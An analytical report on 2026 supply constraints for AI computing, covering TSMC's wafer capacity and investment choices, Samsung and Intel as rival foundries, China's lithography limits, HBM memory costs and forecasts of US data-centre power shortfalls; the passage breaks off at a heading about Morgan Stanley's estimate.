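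Nvidia got more wafers because it asked earlier. Patel says it signed orders it could not cancel, possibly with deposits, while Google and Amazon were still cautious and one of their chips was running a few quarters late. Amazon also uses the 3-nanometre process for both Trainium, its AI chip, and Graviton, an ordinary processor, and TSMC prefers to give wafers to Graviton because it expects steadier demand for ordinary processors. Patel inferred some of this from orders along the supply chain, and says his account of Google is his own interpretation. Still, a designer with money and a good chip could not pay to move up the queue at short notice, whereas a late buyer of gas turbines could.

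New chip designers can increase the supply of wafers indirectly. A firm order gives a foundry a reason to build, and a company that brings its own cash and customers makes the demand forecast more believable. But the wafers arrive two to three years later.

### More computing per wafer and per watt

Better designs can help much sooner than new fabs. Epoch AI puts gains in energy efficiency at 40% a year. At that rate, a site with a fixed grid connection could do nearly four times as much work after four years if its owner replaced all the chips. Demand has grown faster, so better chips have slowed the growth in power use but haven't stopped it.

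Part of the 40% comes from newer manufacturing processes and part from better design. Comparing Nvidia's H100 with its successor, Blackwell, isolates the effect of design, because TSMC makes both on the same generation of process. The Blackwell B200 does about 1.6 times as much raw arithmetic per watt as the H100 but only a little more per die, because it contains two large dies where the H100 has one. By this measure, the new design eased the power limit but did almost nothing for the shortage of wafers.

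Patel gets a very different result from running real models. He puts the gap between the two generations at around twentyfold when well-tuned software serves the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5 at 100 tokens a second. If he is comparing whole chips, that is about ten times as much per die. Most of the gain comes from moving data faster. A large model runs on many chips at once, and DeepSeek spread its own across 160 GPUs. Data moves at tens of terabytes a second or more inside a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and about a tenth of a terabyte a second between racks. A chip that spends less time waiting for data from other chips does more useful work with the same silicon. The twentyfold figure applies to fast responses on particular models, and work that can run more slowly should gain less.

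Specialised chips may add to this. OpenAI claimed in June 2026 that Jalapeño did substantially more per watt than the best existing chips, but The Decoder's *OpenAI and Broadcom unveil "Jalapeño," a custom chip built for LLM inference* noted that nobody had independently checked this. In August, Shan and colleagues tested the chip in OpenAI's laboratories at the company's invitation. They reported that on several leading open models it beat every Nvidia, AMD and Google chip they had been able to test. The title of their report compares Jalapeño with Blackwell, which Nvidia was about to replace.

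AI models have also started to shorten the design work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that changes proposed by its models had shrunk the logic in two of Jalapeño's main computing units by about 13% and 10%. On parts of AMD's flagship GPU, similar changes brought improvements of up to 14% over designs that AMD had already optimised heavily. OpenAI calls this about a year's progress in under five months. These are the company's own figures for individual blocks. The whole chip gains less, because it also holds memory and connections that the changes don't affect. The improvement from one chip generation to the next is still far larger than these gains.

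### Samsung's plant in Texas

Samsung, a distant second to TSMC, is the only other company that already makes leading-edge chips for outside customers in quantity. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined* puts TSMC's foundry revenue at about 11 times Samsung's, and The Korea Herald's *Tesla AI5 milestone boosts Samsung's foundry hopes* reported in April 2026 that Samsung's foundry business was losing around 1 trillion won a quarter. Samsung has used profits from its memory division to cover losses that would have ruined an independent foundry.

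Samsung announced a $17 billion fab in Taylor, Texas, in November 2021 and promised production in the second half of 2024. Tech Times' *Samsung Taylor Fab Production Confirmed for 2027* (2026) reports that the date slipped to 2025, then to late 2026, then to 2027. Some of the delay came from Samsung's decision to skip the planned 4-nanometre process and go straight to 2 nanometres. But work also stalled through 2024 and into 2025, even though Samsung had the site, the permits, a partly built fab and the promise of an American subsidy. Press reports at the time blamed a lack of committed customers as well as poor yields.

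Samsung's half-built fab in Taylor, Texas, got a large order in July 2025, when Tesla signed a $16.5 billion contract that runs to 2033, mainly for Tesla's AI6 chip. According to CNews' *Американская фабрика Samsung начинает выпуск 2 нм чипов* (2026), Samsung began moving equipment into the fab in April 2026 and planned trial production for the autumn and mass production in 2027. On that schedule, the fab would need about two years from the order to volume output. The contract is worth less than half of the $37 billion that Samsung has promised to invest in Texas, so Samsung needs other customers too.

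The planned capacity is 50,000 wafers a month, or about 14% of the world's leading-edge output at the end of 2025. Little of this capacity will serve AI data centres at first. Tesla wants its AI5 and AI6 chips mainly for cars and robots, though it also plans to use AI6 in data centres. AI6 is reportedly delayed by about six months.

Yield will decide whether other designers follow. Samsung does not publish its yields, and estimates vary. Analysts put the yield of its 2-nanometre process at roughly 50% in September 2025, when production of a phone processor began. Tom's Hardware gives about 55% for 2026, while CNews relays reports of a rise from 60% to about 80%. Large AI chips may not reach even the highest of these figures, since yields fall as dies get bigger. Liang (2026), in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, wrote in October that possible orders from Broadcom depended on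 good results at Taylor. Samsung has found it easier to fill its older 4-nanometre line in Korea, which has run at full capacity since late 2025. In July 2026 it raised prices on that line by 10% to 15% for American and Chinese customers.

### Intel's first outside customer

Intel's newest process, 18A, is its attempt to catch up with TSMC. On 18 November 2026 its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, told a conference in Austin that the company had "just signed the first customer" from outside Intel. Intel's technology chief later said the deal was for 18A-P, an improved version that entered early low-volume production in June. Intel did not name the customer or give the size of the order. ABC Money's *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips* (2026) notes that Intel issued no press release or regulatory filing, and that trade reports had linked Microsoft to the process a year earlier.

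Tan said yields on 18A had reached about 70%, after being "horrible" when he took over in March 2025. But according to Mint's *Intel lands first 18A chip customer, takes on TSMC*, he had acknowledged in October that Intel could not meet demand for its own products. An outside order on 18A will therefore compete with Intel's server processors until Intel adds capacity. The first customers may also want ordinary processors rather than AI chips. The analyst Ben Bajarin told CNBC that Amazon, Microsoft and Google were struggling to get enough TSMC capacity for their ordinary processors.

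That could still increase the supply of AI chips, because moving ordinary processors to Intel frees wafer capacity at TSMC. The gain would be small while the order is small, and TSMC would decide who gets the freed capacity.

Intel's packaging business may ease the shortage sooner. On the day of Tan's remark, Intel named Microsoft as the first public customer for EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges inside the package instead of one large interposer. Microsoft will use it for chips in its Azure cloud. Intel had announced a version for high-bandwidth memory in April 2025, according to Zawya's *Intel Foundry gathers customers and partners, outlines priorities* (2025). A designer can have TSMC make the dies and Intel package them. This takes far less redesign than moving die production to Intel, but it doesn't increase the supply of chips if the shortage is of dies.

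### Why designers rarely change foundry

A chip's physical design is specific to one manufacturing process. Each foundry gives its customers a process design kit, a set of files that describes its transistors and the rules for drawing them. Moving a chip to another foundry means repeating the physical design with a different kit, then making new masks and samples and testing again. Tesla needed two versions of AI5 because it had committed to making the chip at both TSMC and Samsung. Musk announced a tape-out in April 2026, and Nam (2026) reported in July, in *Samsung Taylor fab enters production phase for Tesla's AI5 chip*, that the Samsung version had reached the same stage.

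On a new process the wait is much longer, because customers have to start before the kit is finished. Intel gave its lead customers an early kit for 14A, the successor to 18A, in April 2025. OnMSFT reported that a year later Intel had released version 0.5 and was working on version 0.9, which customers need before they can settle their products and volumes. Intel expects the first product in 2027 and volume production in 2028, according to AktienCheck's *Intel Aktie*. On that schedule, volume production would begin three years after Intel shared the early kit.

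The customer also takes most of the risk. In Stratechery, Ben Thompson argues that a chip is a small part of the cost of a whole system, so a cheaper foundry saves little, but if that foundry failed, a designer could lose a whole generation of products. Each company therefore has good reason to stay with TSMC, and their combined choices leave its rivals without the orders that would justify building factories. Samsung's idle site in Texas fits that description closely.

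Thompson thinks the cost of waiting for TSMC will eventually outweigh the risk of leaving it. If customers lose enough sales because they can't get chips, it will be worth paying whatever it takes to make Samsung or Intel a workable choice. He adds that the threat of losing business would also push TSMC, which is cautious about its own spending, to build more. By late 2026 there were signs that customers were looking beyond TSMC, but few firm orders. The Information's *Anthropic in Talks With Samsung to Manufacture Custom AI Chip* reported one possible customer. Lee (2026), in *Samsung flooded with foundry inquiries in U.S*, wrote that Google and AMD were reconsidering Samsung, partly because TSMC keeps its most advanced production in Taiwan.

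Political support has also favored factories other than TSMC's. The American government took a 10% stake in Intel in August 2025. Nvidia then invested $5 billion in Intel, though Nvidia had sold a quarter of its holding by the end of September 2026. Neither stake obliges anyone to order wafers. Tesla's contract with Samsung did more for the supply of leading-edge chips than either investment, because it gave Samsung a reason to finish a fab.

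### China: electricity without the machines

Unlike the United States, China is short of chips rather than electricity. Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that China adds more electricity capacity each year than the rest of the world combined. Its government is also willing to spend heavily on chips, and Patel thinks China has more engineers working on them than its rivals and a greater desire to invest in them. But export controls stop ASML from selling EUV machines to China.

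Chinese fabs instead use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technology. They can still print 7-nanometre chips by exposing the finest layers several times, but this takes longer and leaves more room for error. Patel says all of China's 7- and 14-nanometre production uses DUV machines from ASML, so even this capacity depends on a foreign supplier.

China does not publish how many AI chips it makes. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei, the leading Chinese designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. He had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and some outside estimates were several times higher. Nvidia had sold more than 3.5 million Blackwell processors, each far more powerful than a Huawei chip.

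Ample electricity makes up for some of this, since a 7-nanometre chip needs more power than a newer one to do the same computing. Dwarkesh Patel suggested that the West could also return to its old 7-nanometre fabs if newer ones ran short. Dylan Patel agreed that this might happen if computing became valuable enough, but he doubted that modern designs would recover most of the lost performance. Larger transistors fit less computing onto each chip, so a model has to be spread over more chips, and more time goes to moving data between them. Huawei has tried to close the gap by joining two dies in one package, but TSMC's customers can do the same with better silicon, as Nvidia does.

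China's shortage is partly its own choice. The United States has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip in China, but the Chinese government requires companies to get approval to buy it. Graylin cites remarks by the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, which suggest that none had been sold there by the spring of 2026. Graylin thinks the controls encourage Chinese chipmakers, though he still puts them one to two generations behind. China may accept fewer chips for some years to build its own industry.

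Patel expects China to make its own DUV machines by 2030, perhaps 100 a year, though he calls any estimate a shot in the dark. He also expects it to have working EUV machines by then, but not to be making them in volume. ASML had working EUV machines in the early 2010s and needed another five to seven years to make them reliable enough for mass production. China may go faster, since it knows the method works and can study ASML's machines. At ASML's pace, a Chinese machine that first works in 2030 would be ready for mass production between 2035 and 2037.

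## 2026: shortages of advanced wafers and memory

On TSMC's earnings call in January 2026, its chief executive, C.C. Wei, described American cloud companies as having enough electricity but too few chips, like China. An analyst had asked how TSMC allowed for the risk that data centres would lack power. Wei said he had put the same question to a cloud company that buys his customers' chips. It told him that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck" and asked him to pay no attention to anything else until he had solved that. Later in the call, Wei said he also thought that TSMC's wafers were still the limit and that the United States still had abundant power.

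This was about two months after Nadella said that Microsoft's chips might sit in a warehouse for lack of power. A cloud company that wants more wafers has a reason to tell TSMC not to worry about electricity. Wei's source also said it had planned its power supply five or six years earlier, but a plan made before ChatGPT is unlikely to have allowed for the demand of 2026. Still, Wei had good reason to check, because TSMC would lose a great deal of money if it built fabs for chips that customers couldn't power. He said TSMC had also looked at the supply of turbines, racks and cooling systems, and had found no problem so far.

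He did worry about Taiwan's electricity supply, because TSMC needs power for its new fabs. Events in the Middle East had raised doubts about fuel, but in April, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), the finance chief, Wendell Huang, said that the government had secured enough liquefied natural gas through at least May and that he expected no disruption. Still, a long power shortage in Taiwan would cut the supply of AI chips everywhere, including in places with plenty of electricity.

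### Why the money spent in 2026 adds almost nothing that year

An analyst on the January call asked whether TSMC's higher spending would bring supply and demand into balance in 2027. Wei answered that a new fab takes two to three years to build. He put the 2026 budget's contribution to that year's output at "almost none", with a little in 2027, and said he was really looking at supply for 2028 and 2029. In April he added that a finished fab needs another one to two years to reach full output. A new fab therefore takes three to five years from the decision to build to full output, close to the four to six years that a large gas plant now needs.

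TSMC got more from the fabs it already owned by raising their productivity, converting some 5-nanometre tools to 3-nanometre work, and moving jobs between its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines. These measures achieved more than the company had expected. In January it forecast that revenue would grow by close to 30% in 2026. By October the forecast was about 44%, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026). The difference is about $17 billion of sales, none of it from fabs that TSMC decided to build that year.

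Part of the revenue increase must come from higher prices. An analyst on the January call estimated that TSMC's average wafer price had risen about 20% in each of the previous two years, partly because customers were moving to more expensive processes. If it rose 20% again in 2026, revenue growth of 44% would mean about 20% more wafers.

AI and server chips accounted for nearly all of TSMC's growth. TSMC reports them in a category called high-performance computing, which also covers networking chips and ordinary processors. Sales in this category rose from an average of about $17.7 billion a quarter in 2025 to about $31.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026, while smartphone chip sales rose from about $8.9 billion to $9.8 billion. Aschenbrenner had expected AI to grow for a while by taking a larger share of TSMC's output, and by this measure it did.

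TSMC normally stops adding capacity for a process once it has built what it planned, but it also announced three more fabs for 3-nanometre chips in April and a fourth in October. The dates below include the changes Wei gave in October, from the transcript that 张 (2026) published in *台积电法说会* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

| New 3-nanometre fab | Start of volume production |
|---|---|
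| Tainan, Taiwan | first half of 2027 |
| Arizona, second fab | third quarter of 2027 |
| Tainan, a further fab | first half of 2028 |
| Japan, second fab | 2028 |

TSMC also expects its 2-nanometre capacity to more than double in 2027. The fabs that will add this capacity were already under construction before the 2026 budget, so they should bring the first large increase in wafers.

### TSMC's spending and its customers' spending

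TSMC spent $40.9 billion on plant and equipment in 2025, up 37% from 2024. It planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, then raised that to between $60 billion and $64 billion in July. At the same time it added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, for a total of $265 billion, according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei gave no dates for the Arizona spending and said the schedule would depend on the market, so it is not a firm commitment.

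These are record sums, but TSMC's sales have grown almost as fast.

| Year | Capital spending | Revenue | Spending as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $29.8 billion | about $90 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $40.9 billion | $122 billion | 34% |
| 2026 (plan and forecast) | $60 to $64 billion | about $176 billion | 34% to 36% |

The company is therefore investing about the same share of its income as it did before the shortage of wafers for AI chips became obvious. Huang said in April that he expected revenue to keep growing faster than capital spending over the next several years. He also warned in January that 2-nanometre capacity costs substantially more than the same amount of 3-nanometre capacity, so capacity grows more slowly than the budget.

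The cloud companies have raised their spending faster than TSMC. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026, up 77% from $410 billion in 2025, according to a Financial Times count reported by Tom's Hardware. TSMC's budget rose by about 52%, based on the middle of its planned range. In 2025 TSMC invested about $10 for every $100 that the four companies spent, and in 2026 it plans to invest about $8.60. The comparison is rough, since the cloud companies' money also pays for land, buildings, memory and, in Amazon's case, warehouses. The wafers that TSMC's 2026 budget pays for will mostly arrive in 2028 or later, and the gap could be wider by then if the cloud companies are still raising their budgets.

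TSMC may also have trouble spending the money. It had spent $40.64 billion by the end of September, according to Market Business News' *TSMC forecasts another sales jump after profit rises 68.7%*. It would need to spend $19.4 billion in the fourth quarter to reach even the bottom of its range, almost 25% more than in any earlier quarter of the year. In July Huang said he foresaw no bottlenecks to the expansion. In October he said the supply of tools was tight, though TSMC had arranged its orders well in advance.

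### Why a foundry may build too little

Wei told analysts in January that he was "very nervous" about whether the demand for AI was real, and that careless investment would be "a big disaster" for TSMC. Unlike most businesses, a foundry can cut little of its spending when sales fall, because most of its costs are for factories and equipment it has already bought.

A simple calculation shows when a new fab is worth the risk. Let K be the yearly cost of owning it, R the yearly revenue from a full fab after running costs, and p the chance that orders fill it. The fab pays if

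p × R > K, or p > K ÷ R.

TSMC's production costs are about a third of its revenue. If nearly all of that is the cost of fabs, K ÷ R is about a third, and TSMC should build even when it thinks a fab is almost twice as likely to stand empty as to fill. Real fabs are less attractive than that, partly because new ones earn less than the average at first. TSMC's 3-nanometre process began production in late 2022, and the company expects it to reach the company's average margin only in the second half of 2026. Prices would also fall in a slump, which would reduce earnings from every other fab TSMC owns. Even so, fixed costs alone do not fully explain TSMC's caution at today's margins.

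The calculation leaves out what customers do if TSMC doesn't build. Many of them have nowhere else to go, so they wait, and their orders fill TSMC's existing fabs in a later and perhaps leaner year. Only the orders that TSMC would otherwise lose count as a gain from building. If a share s of customers would wait, the condition becomes

p > K ÷ ((1 − s) × R).

If K ÷ R is one third and half of the customers would wait, TSMC needs to be more than two-thirds sure of the demand to justify building the fab. If two-thirds of them would wait, even certainty about the demand would not justify it. Tight supply also keeps the existing fabs full, and Huang listed high utilisation among the reasons for TSMC's profits.

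If the memory and power are available, cloud companies lose nearly four times as much each year from a missing fab as TSMC would lose from an empty one. A fab that makes 20,000 wafers a month produces 240,000 a year, enough for about 4.4 GW of Nvidia's Rubin chips by Dylan Patel's estimate of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt. At $10 billion a year per gigawatt, those chips would rent for about $44 billion a year, and at the 35% margin Patel gives for a typical H100 contract, their owners would keep about $15 billion. An empty $20 billion fab, written off over five years, would cost TSMC $4 billion a year.

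This arithmetic supports Ben Thompson's argument in Stratechery that TSMC's caution moves the risk to the cloud companies. He thought they could lose hundreds of billions of dollars in revenue. In his view, asking TSMC to build more cannot work because TSMC would have to take the risk back, so the only remedy is competition from Samsung or Intel. Any fabs those rivals built would be in addition to TSMC's own.

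### Would competition help?

In terms of the calculation above, Thompson claims that competition lowers s. That part of his argument is sound, but his evidence for the damage already done is weaker.

He quotes executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta, who all said in late 2025 that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply. He takes this as proof that TSMC's caution had cost these companies sales. But they were short of computing capacity, which requires buildings and power as well as chips, and Nadella said that same autumn that Microsoft's problem was power and finished buildings. The timing also only partly supports his argument. A dip in fab spending in 2023 and 2024 should lead to a wafer shortage from about 2026, and it did. In 2025, though, packaging and memory were the tighter limits, and AI chips used only about a tenth of the world's leading-edge wafers.

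TSMC has changed what it says about competition. In April, an analyst asked whether it would spend more to stop customers from turning to rivals, and Wei replied that it planned capacity for its customers' demand, "not because of our competitor". In July he said that "every time when we think about business, we consider the competition". TSMC raised its budget the same day, which seems to support Thompson. Morningstar, the investment research firm, offered the simpler explanation that the cloud companies had raised their own budgets for 2027.

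By October Wei was using even stronger competitive language, saying he did not want to "leave food on the table for others", as 聯合新聞網's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026) reported. He also said TSMC was talking to Terafab, Elon Musk's project to build chip factories, about using its capacity, on condition that TSMC ran any shared fab. TSMC had sent a team to assess sites in Texas. It left its 2026 budget unchanged, but only two and a half months of the year remained, so its spending plan for 2027 will be a better test of its intentions. Wallstreetcn, citing Bloomberg, reported that analysts on average forecast 2027 spending of $75 billion, with Goldman Sachs at $85 billion and UBS at $90 billion. At the average forecast, spending would rise by about a fifth, more slowly than in 2026.

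Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging capacity was so short that it limited his customers' growth, and that he hoped Intel's alternative would succeed. If another company packages the chips, TSMC can sell more wafers, which make up most of its business.

New competition in wafers would also not help before about 2030. Wei said that changing foundry takes about five years, including learning the process, testing chips on it, preparing capacity and raising output. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but Samsung's plant in Texas and Intel's three years from early design kit to planned production suggest similarly long delays.

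The memory industry is a better test of Thompson's remedy, competition, than anything TSMC's managers say. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron all make HBM and compete for the same customers, yet memory is short, and its price has risen much more than the price of TSMC's wafers. Memory makers also have high fixed costs, and their products are easier to substitute for one another, so a company that overbuilds lowers prices for itself and everyone else. Competition may end a shortage sooner, because each company fears losing customers to the others, but it doesn't prevent one.

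### Guarantees from the buyers

Buyers such as cloud companies and chip designers could also take back some of the risk by paying in advance, or by signing contracts that oblige them to pay for wafers whether or not they use them. On the figures above, cloud companies that promised to cover the full $4 billion annual cost of an idle fab would risk $4 billion to gain $15 billion, so the promise would be worthwhile if they thought there was more than about a one-in-five chance of needing the fab.

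TSMC does not need the cash. It held about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September 2026, twice its budget for the year. In 2025, it had about $32 billion left after paying for all its new plant, and it paid out roughly $15 billion of that in dividends. A contract would instead give it better information about demand and protection if that demand fails. In July, Wei said he believes that each customer tells him the truth about its needs, but "all the truth together is not a truth", because every chief executive plans to win. Two companies that both expect to capture the same market will both order chips for it. Utilities face the same double counting in their connection queues, and large deposits help there too.

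Firm commitments already exist on a smaller scale. Nvidia got more of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers than its rivals partly by placing orders it could not cancel, and Tesla's contract gave Samsung a reason to finish its Texas fab. Wei said in January that cloud companies had begun to ask TSMC directly for capacity, although they get most of their chips through designers such as Nvidia. That makes guarantees easier to arrange, because the companies with the most to lose from a shortage are now talking to TSMC.

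TSMC might not want them, because a buyer that had paid for a fab would expect priority, and TSMC said in April that it does not "play favorites among our customers". Some buyers might also be unable to honor a guarantee. A large cloud company could pay for an idle fab for years, but many AI developers depend on investors for money, and a slump that left the fab idle might also leave them unable to pay.

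TSMC could instead raise its prices, which would compensate it for the risk without any contract. Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much, but that his customers would not survive it. That is probably true of makers of cheap phones, but not of Nvidia. Epoch AI's figures imply that the logic dies in all the AI chips of the four largest designers cost about $7 billion in 2025, so a fourfold price would have added about $20 billion. Nvidia alone sold $194 billion of data-centre products in that period. TSMC prefers what Huang calls "strategic, not opportunistic" pricing, and he said that its recent price rises had only covered higher costs. So customers get leading-edge wafers by ordering early and waiting, and much of what AI companies would pay for faster delivery stays with them or with the designers.

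None of these remedies could help much before 2028. Even with a contract signed in late 2026, TSMC would have to build a fab and buy tools, and ASML did not announce until July 2026 that it would expand its output of EUV machines for 2028.

### How memory makers build HBM

In memory the shortage did raise prices, and the way HBM is made helps to explain why it affected buyers far outside AI.

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers. A memory maker prints DRAM dies on a wafer, then etches thousands of holes through the silicon and fills them with copper so that signals can pass vertically through each die. It grinds the wafer until it is thinner than a hair, cuts out the dies and bonds 8, 12 or more of them into a stack. A base die at the bottom controls the stack and connects it to the processor.

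The vertical connections let a processor read from the whole stack through over a thousand wires at once, more than ordinary memory allows. They also take up space, so an HBM die is larger than an ordinary DRAM die that stores the same amount, and fewer fit on a wafer. Stacking adds further losses because one bad layer usually wastes all the others. If each layer has a 99% chance of bonding correctly, about 89% of 12-layer stacks work. At 98%, about 78% do.

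Micron has said that HBM needs about three times as many wafers as ordinary memory to store the same amount of data. If a memory maker with a fixed number of wafers moves a tenth of them to HBM, it makes 10% less ordinary memory and gains HBM equal to only about 3% of its former output. Its total memory production falls by nearly 7%, while AI servers also need more ordinary memory for their other processors. Makers of phones and personal computers have to compete for what remains.

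HBM also adds to the demand for TSMC's wafers. In April, Wei listed HBM base dies among the uses of the 3-nanometre process when he explained why it needed more capacity. Memory makers used to produce base dies themselves, but the newest stacks need faster circuits. The shortage of leading-edge logic can therefore limit the expansion of HBM.

### What memory costs

Epoch AI estimated how much the four largest designers of AI chips spent on each kind of component. For each chip, it multiplied the cost of the parts by the number produced, then totaled the results by quarter.

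| Component | Share in early 2024 | Share in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (HBM) | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic dies | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | about 10% |

Total spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the $30 billion increase. That implies spending on memory grew from about $12 billion to $32 billion, while spending on everything else roughly doubled.

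The uncertainty is large, but it doesn't change the conclusion that memory's share of chip designers' spending on parts rose. When Epoch varied only the cost of memory, that share was 48% to 56% in early 2024 and 60% to 67% in late 2025. The two ranges would overlap only if all the other costs were at the opposite extreme at the same time, which is unlikely. The rise in spending does not by itself show that memory became more expensive, because newer chips carry more of it. But by late 2025, most of the money that chip designers spent on parts was going to three memory companies.

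The suppliers' profits in 2026 are evidence about prices. In July Wei said he was jealous of a memory company with a gross margin of 86%, meaning it sells its products for about seven times what they cost to make. TSMC's own margin was about 68%, so its prices were roughly three times its costs. In October Samsung, which makes memory and many other products, forecast that its quarterly operating profit would be more than 780% higher than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026).

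AI companies can pay such prices more easily than other buyers can. Doubling the price of the HBM in AI chips in 2025 would have added about $32 billion to the cost of the chips, equal to a sixth of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Makers of cheap phones have no comparable margin. Wei said in April that higher memory prices had already weakened the market for phones and personal computers, though expensive phones were still selling well. Weaker phone sales also free some wafers at TSMC, so the memory shortage slightly eases the shortage of logic chips.

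Profits of this size give memory makers the money and motive to expand, which should end a shortage, according to the argument about chips and investment. But they have to build the fabs first. At the end of 2025, Micron expected the first wafers from a new fab in Idaho in mid-2027, SK Hynix planned to open the first fab of a new site at Yongin in South Korea in 2027, and Samsung was aiming for 2028 with another plant at Pyeongtaek. Each fab will need time to raise its output, so most of the new memory should arrive in about the same years as TSMC's new wafers.

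### When the shortages might end

Forecasts for the end of the shortage run from early 2028 to after 2030. TechRadar's article on American data centres forecast that hardware shortages would ease by early 2028. In January Wei hoped the gap between supply and demand for TSMC's wafers would narrow in 2028 and 2029. By October the company expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026, as 박 (2026), in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박[종합]*, reported for the Korean site iNews24. SK Hynix, which has the longest forecast for memory, expects the shortage to last through 2030.

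SK Hynix's forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that high prices quickly bring new supply. A memory fab ordered in 2026 could be running by 2029. If the shortage lasts longer than that, either demand will keep growing faster than three rich companies can build, or the companies don't intend to build enough to end it. The forecast doesn't show which. A company that expects to sell at seven times its costs also benefits when customers believe memory will stay scarce, because they then sign longer contracts at higher prices.

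TSMC's statement deserves somewhat more weight, since a growing shortage embarrasses a company that promises to support its customers. TSMC said its estimate of demand already accounted for the cloud companies' finances and power supplies, which it had begun to check itself. It also said its capacity had historically grown by only a mid-to-high single-digit percentage each year, which helps explain how quickly AI orders exceeded it.

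Demand could also fall before the new fabs open, as it did when the pandemic shortage ended. Asian chip shares dropped sharply on the day of TSMC's October call, over fears about interest rates, the cost of building data centres and calls for American AI developers to slow down. TSMC said it saw no sign of weaker demand. Zavier Wong, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told AFP that if the biggest buyers began to pace their spending, "chipmakers would feel it quickly". Wei expects strong demand until 2029 or 2030 but said he was not sure whether it would dip before then. A dip in 2028 would come just as the fabs TSMC is now paying for start production.

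## Late 2026: chips without powered buildings, and local limits on data centres

While Google and Amazon waited for more of TSMC's wafers, analysts and executives again warned about electricity. Linglan Wang of the research firm Gartner said in June 2026 that "AI capacity is now constrained by power availability" (ICT Business, *Data Center Electricity Consumption Set to Grow 26 Percent in 2026*). In July, *AI data centers face mounting power hurdles as Taiwan grid strain deepens* (Liu, 2026) described the same problem in Taiwan, whose grid must also supply TSMC's new fabs.

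In September, Amin Vahdat, a Google technology chief, told a chip industry fair in Taipei that power had replaced chips as the main bottleneck, according to 新浪网's *集邦咨询：AI基建瓶颈正从“缺芯”转向“缺电”* (2026). Patel had said in March that Google couldn't get enough of its own chips made. Both may be right, because Google could be short of power for its largest systems and short of chips overall. Vahdat was talking about systems of a million linked chips. At 1 kW a chip, such a system would need about 2.5 GW by Epoch AI's conversion, twice the size of OpenAI's campus in Abilene.

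TrendForce also changed its emphasis over the summer. In June, TrendForce (2026) judged that most American power markets had enough generation for the data centres already approved, and expected opening dates to depend on grid connections and on supplies of memory and ordinary processors. By September it was calling power and the grid the next bottleneck. The gap between AI server growth and grid construction is widest in the United States, according to TrendForce's *AI Server Boom Outpaces U.S. Grid Buildout* (2026), with delays concentrated in three grid regions: PJM in the east, ERCOT in Texas and MISO in the Midwest.

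TrendForce estimated in September that the world's data centres would need 161 GW in 2026 and 490.7 GW in 2030. It expected grids to be able to deliver only 222.6 GW in 2030, leaving a gap of 268 GW. But TrendForce bases its demand estimate on the servers it expects manufacturers to ship, so the estimate, like RAND's in 2025, assumes that the chips will be made. Gartner allows for parts shortages and cancelled projects, and expects demand of 132 GW in 2026 and 290 GW in 2030. Using Gartner's demand with TrendForce's supply cuts the 2030 gap to about 67 GW, though the firms may define demand differently.

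These figures also describe capacity, which is much larger than average use. Gartner (2026) expects data centres to use 565 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2026, an average of 64 GW, or about half of the 132 GW. A region can therefore have enough electricity over the year and still be unable to connect a new site.

### Morgan Stanley's shortfall

In the most widely quoted warning, the investment bank Morgan Stanley estimated in September that American data centre developers would be 32 GW short of power through 2028, about 34% of what they needed. An October report put the shortfall at 68 GW by 2029, according to The Tribune, while EconoTimes' *Morgan Stanley Sees Five Gigawatts of U.S. Data Center Capacity Moving* (2026) gives 72 GW. Both totals account for gas turbines, fuel cells and other ways to get power without relying on the grid.

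The bank has revised the estimate several times. The table combines four accounts of it: *Morgan Stanley sees up to 20% shortage of US power* (Investing.com, 2025); *Can the grid deliver the watts the chips have already ordered?* (Waggs, 2026), a newsletter that reproduces figures from the bank's client workbook; one from The Tribune; and *Allarme di Morgan Stanley*, from the Italian site Scenari Economici.

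| Date of estimate | New US demand through 2028 | Gap before special measures | Gap after them |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | about 65 GW (implied) | 44 GW | about 13 GW |
| June 2026 | 68 GW | 38 GW | about 11 GW |
| September 2026 | 97 GW | | 32 GW |
| 26 October 2026 | 116 GW | 70 GW | 43 GW, or 38 GW if some work moves to Asia |

The gap grew because the bank raised its forecast of demand. In June it expected developers to find power for about 57 GW of the 68 GW they needed. By late October its forecast of supply had risen by 16 GW, to 73 GW, but its forecast of demand had risen by 48 GW. Part of that rise came from counting demand the bank had left out, including storage, networking and other parts of the server cabinets, as well as growth in ordinary data centres. A cabinet of 72 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs draws about 234 kW, of which the GPUs take only 166 kW.

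Like Epoch AI's 2024 estimate of the power left for AI, the gap changes a lot with small changes in demand. If demand were 10% below the October figure, for example because of a memory shortage, the 43 GW gap would shrink to about 31 GW.

### How the bank gets from 70 GW to 38 GW

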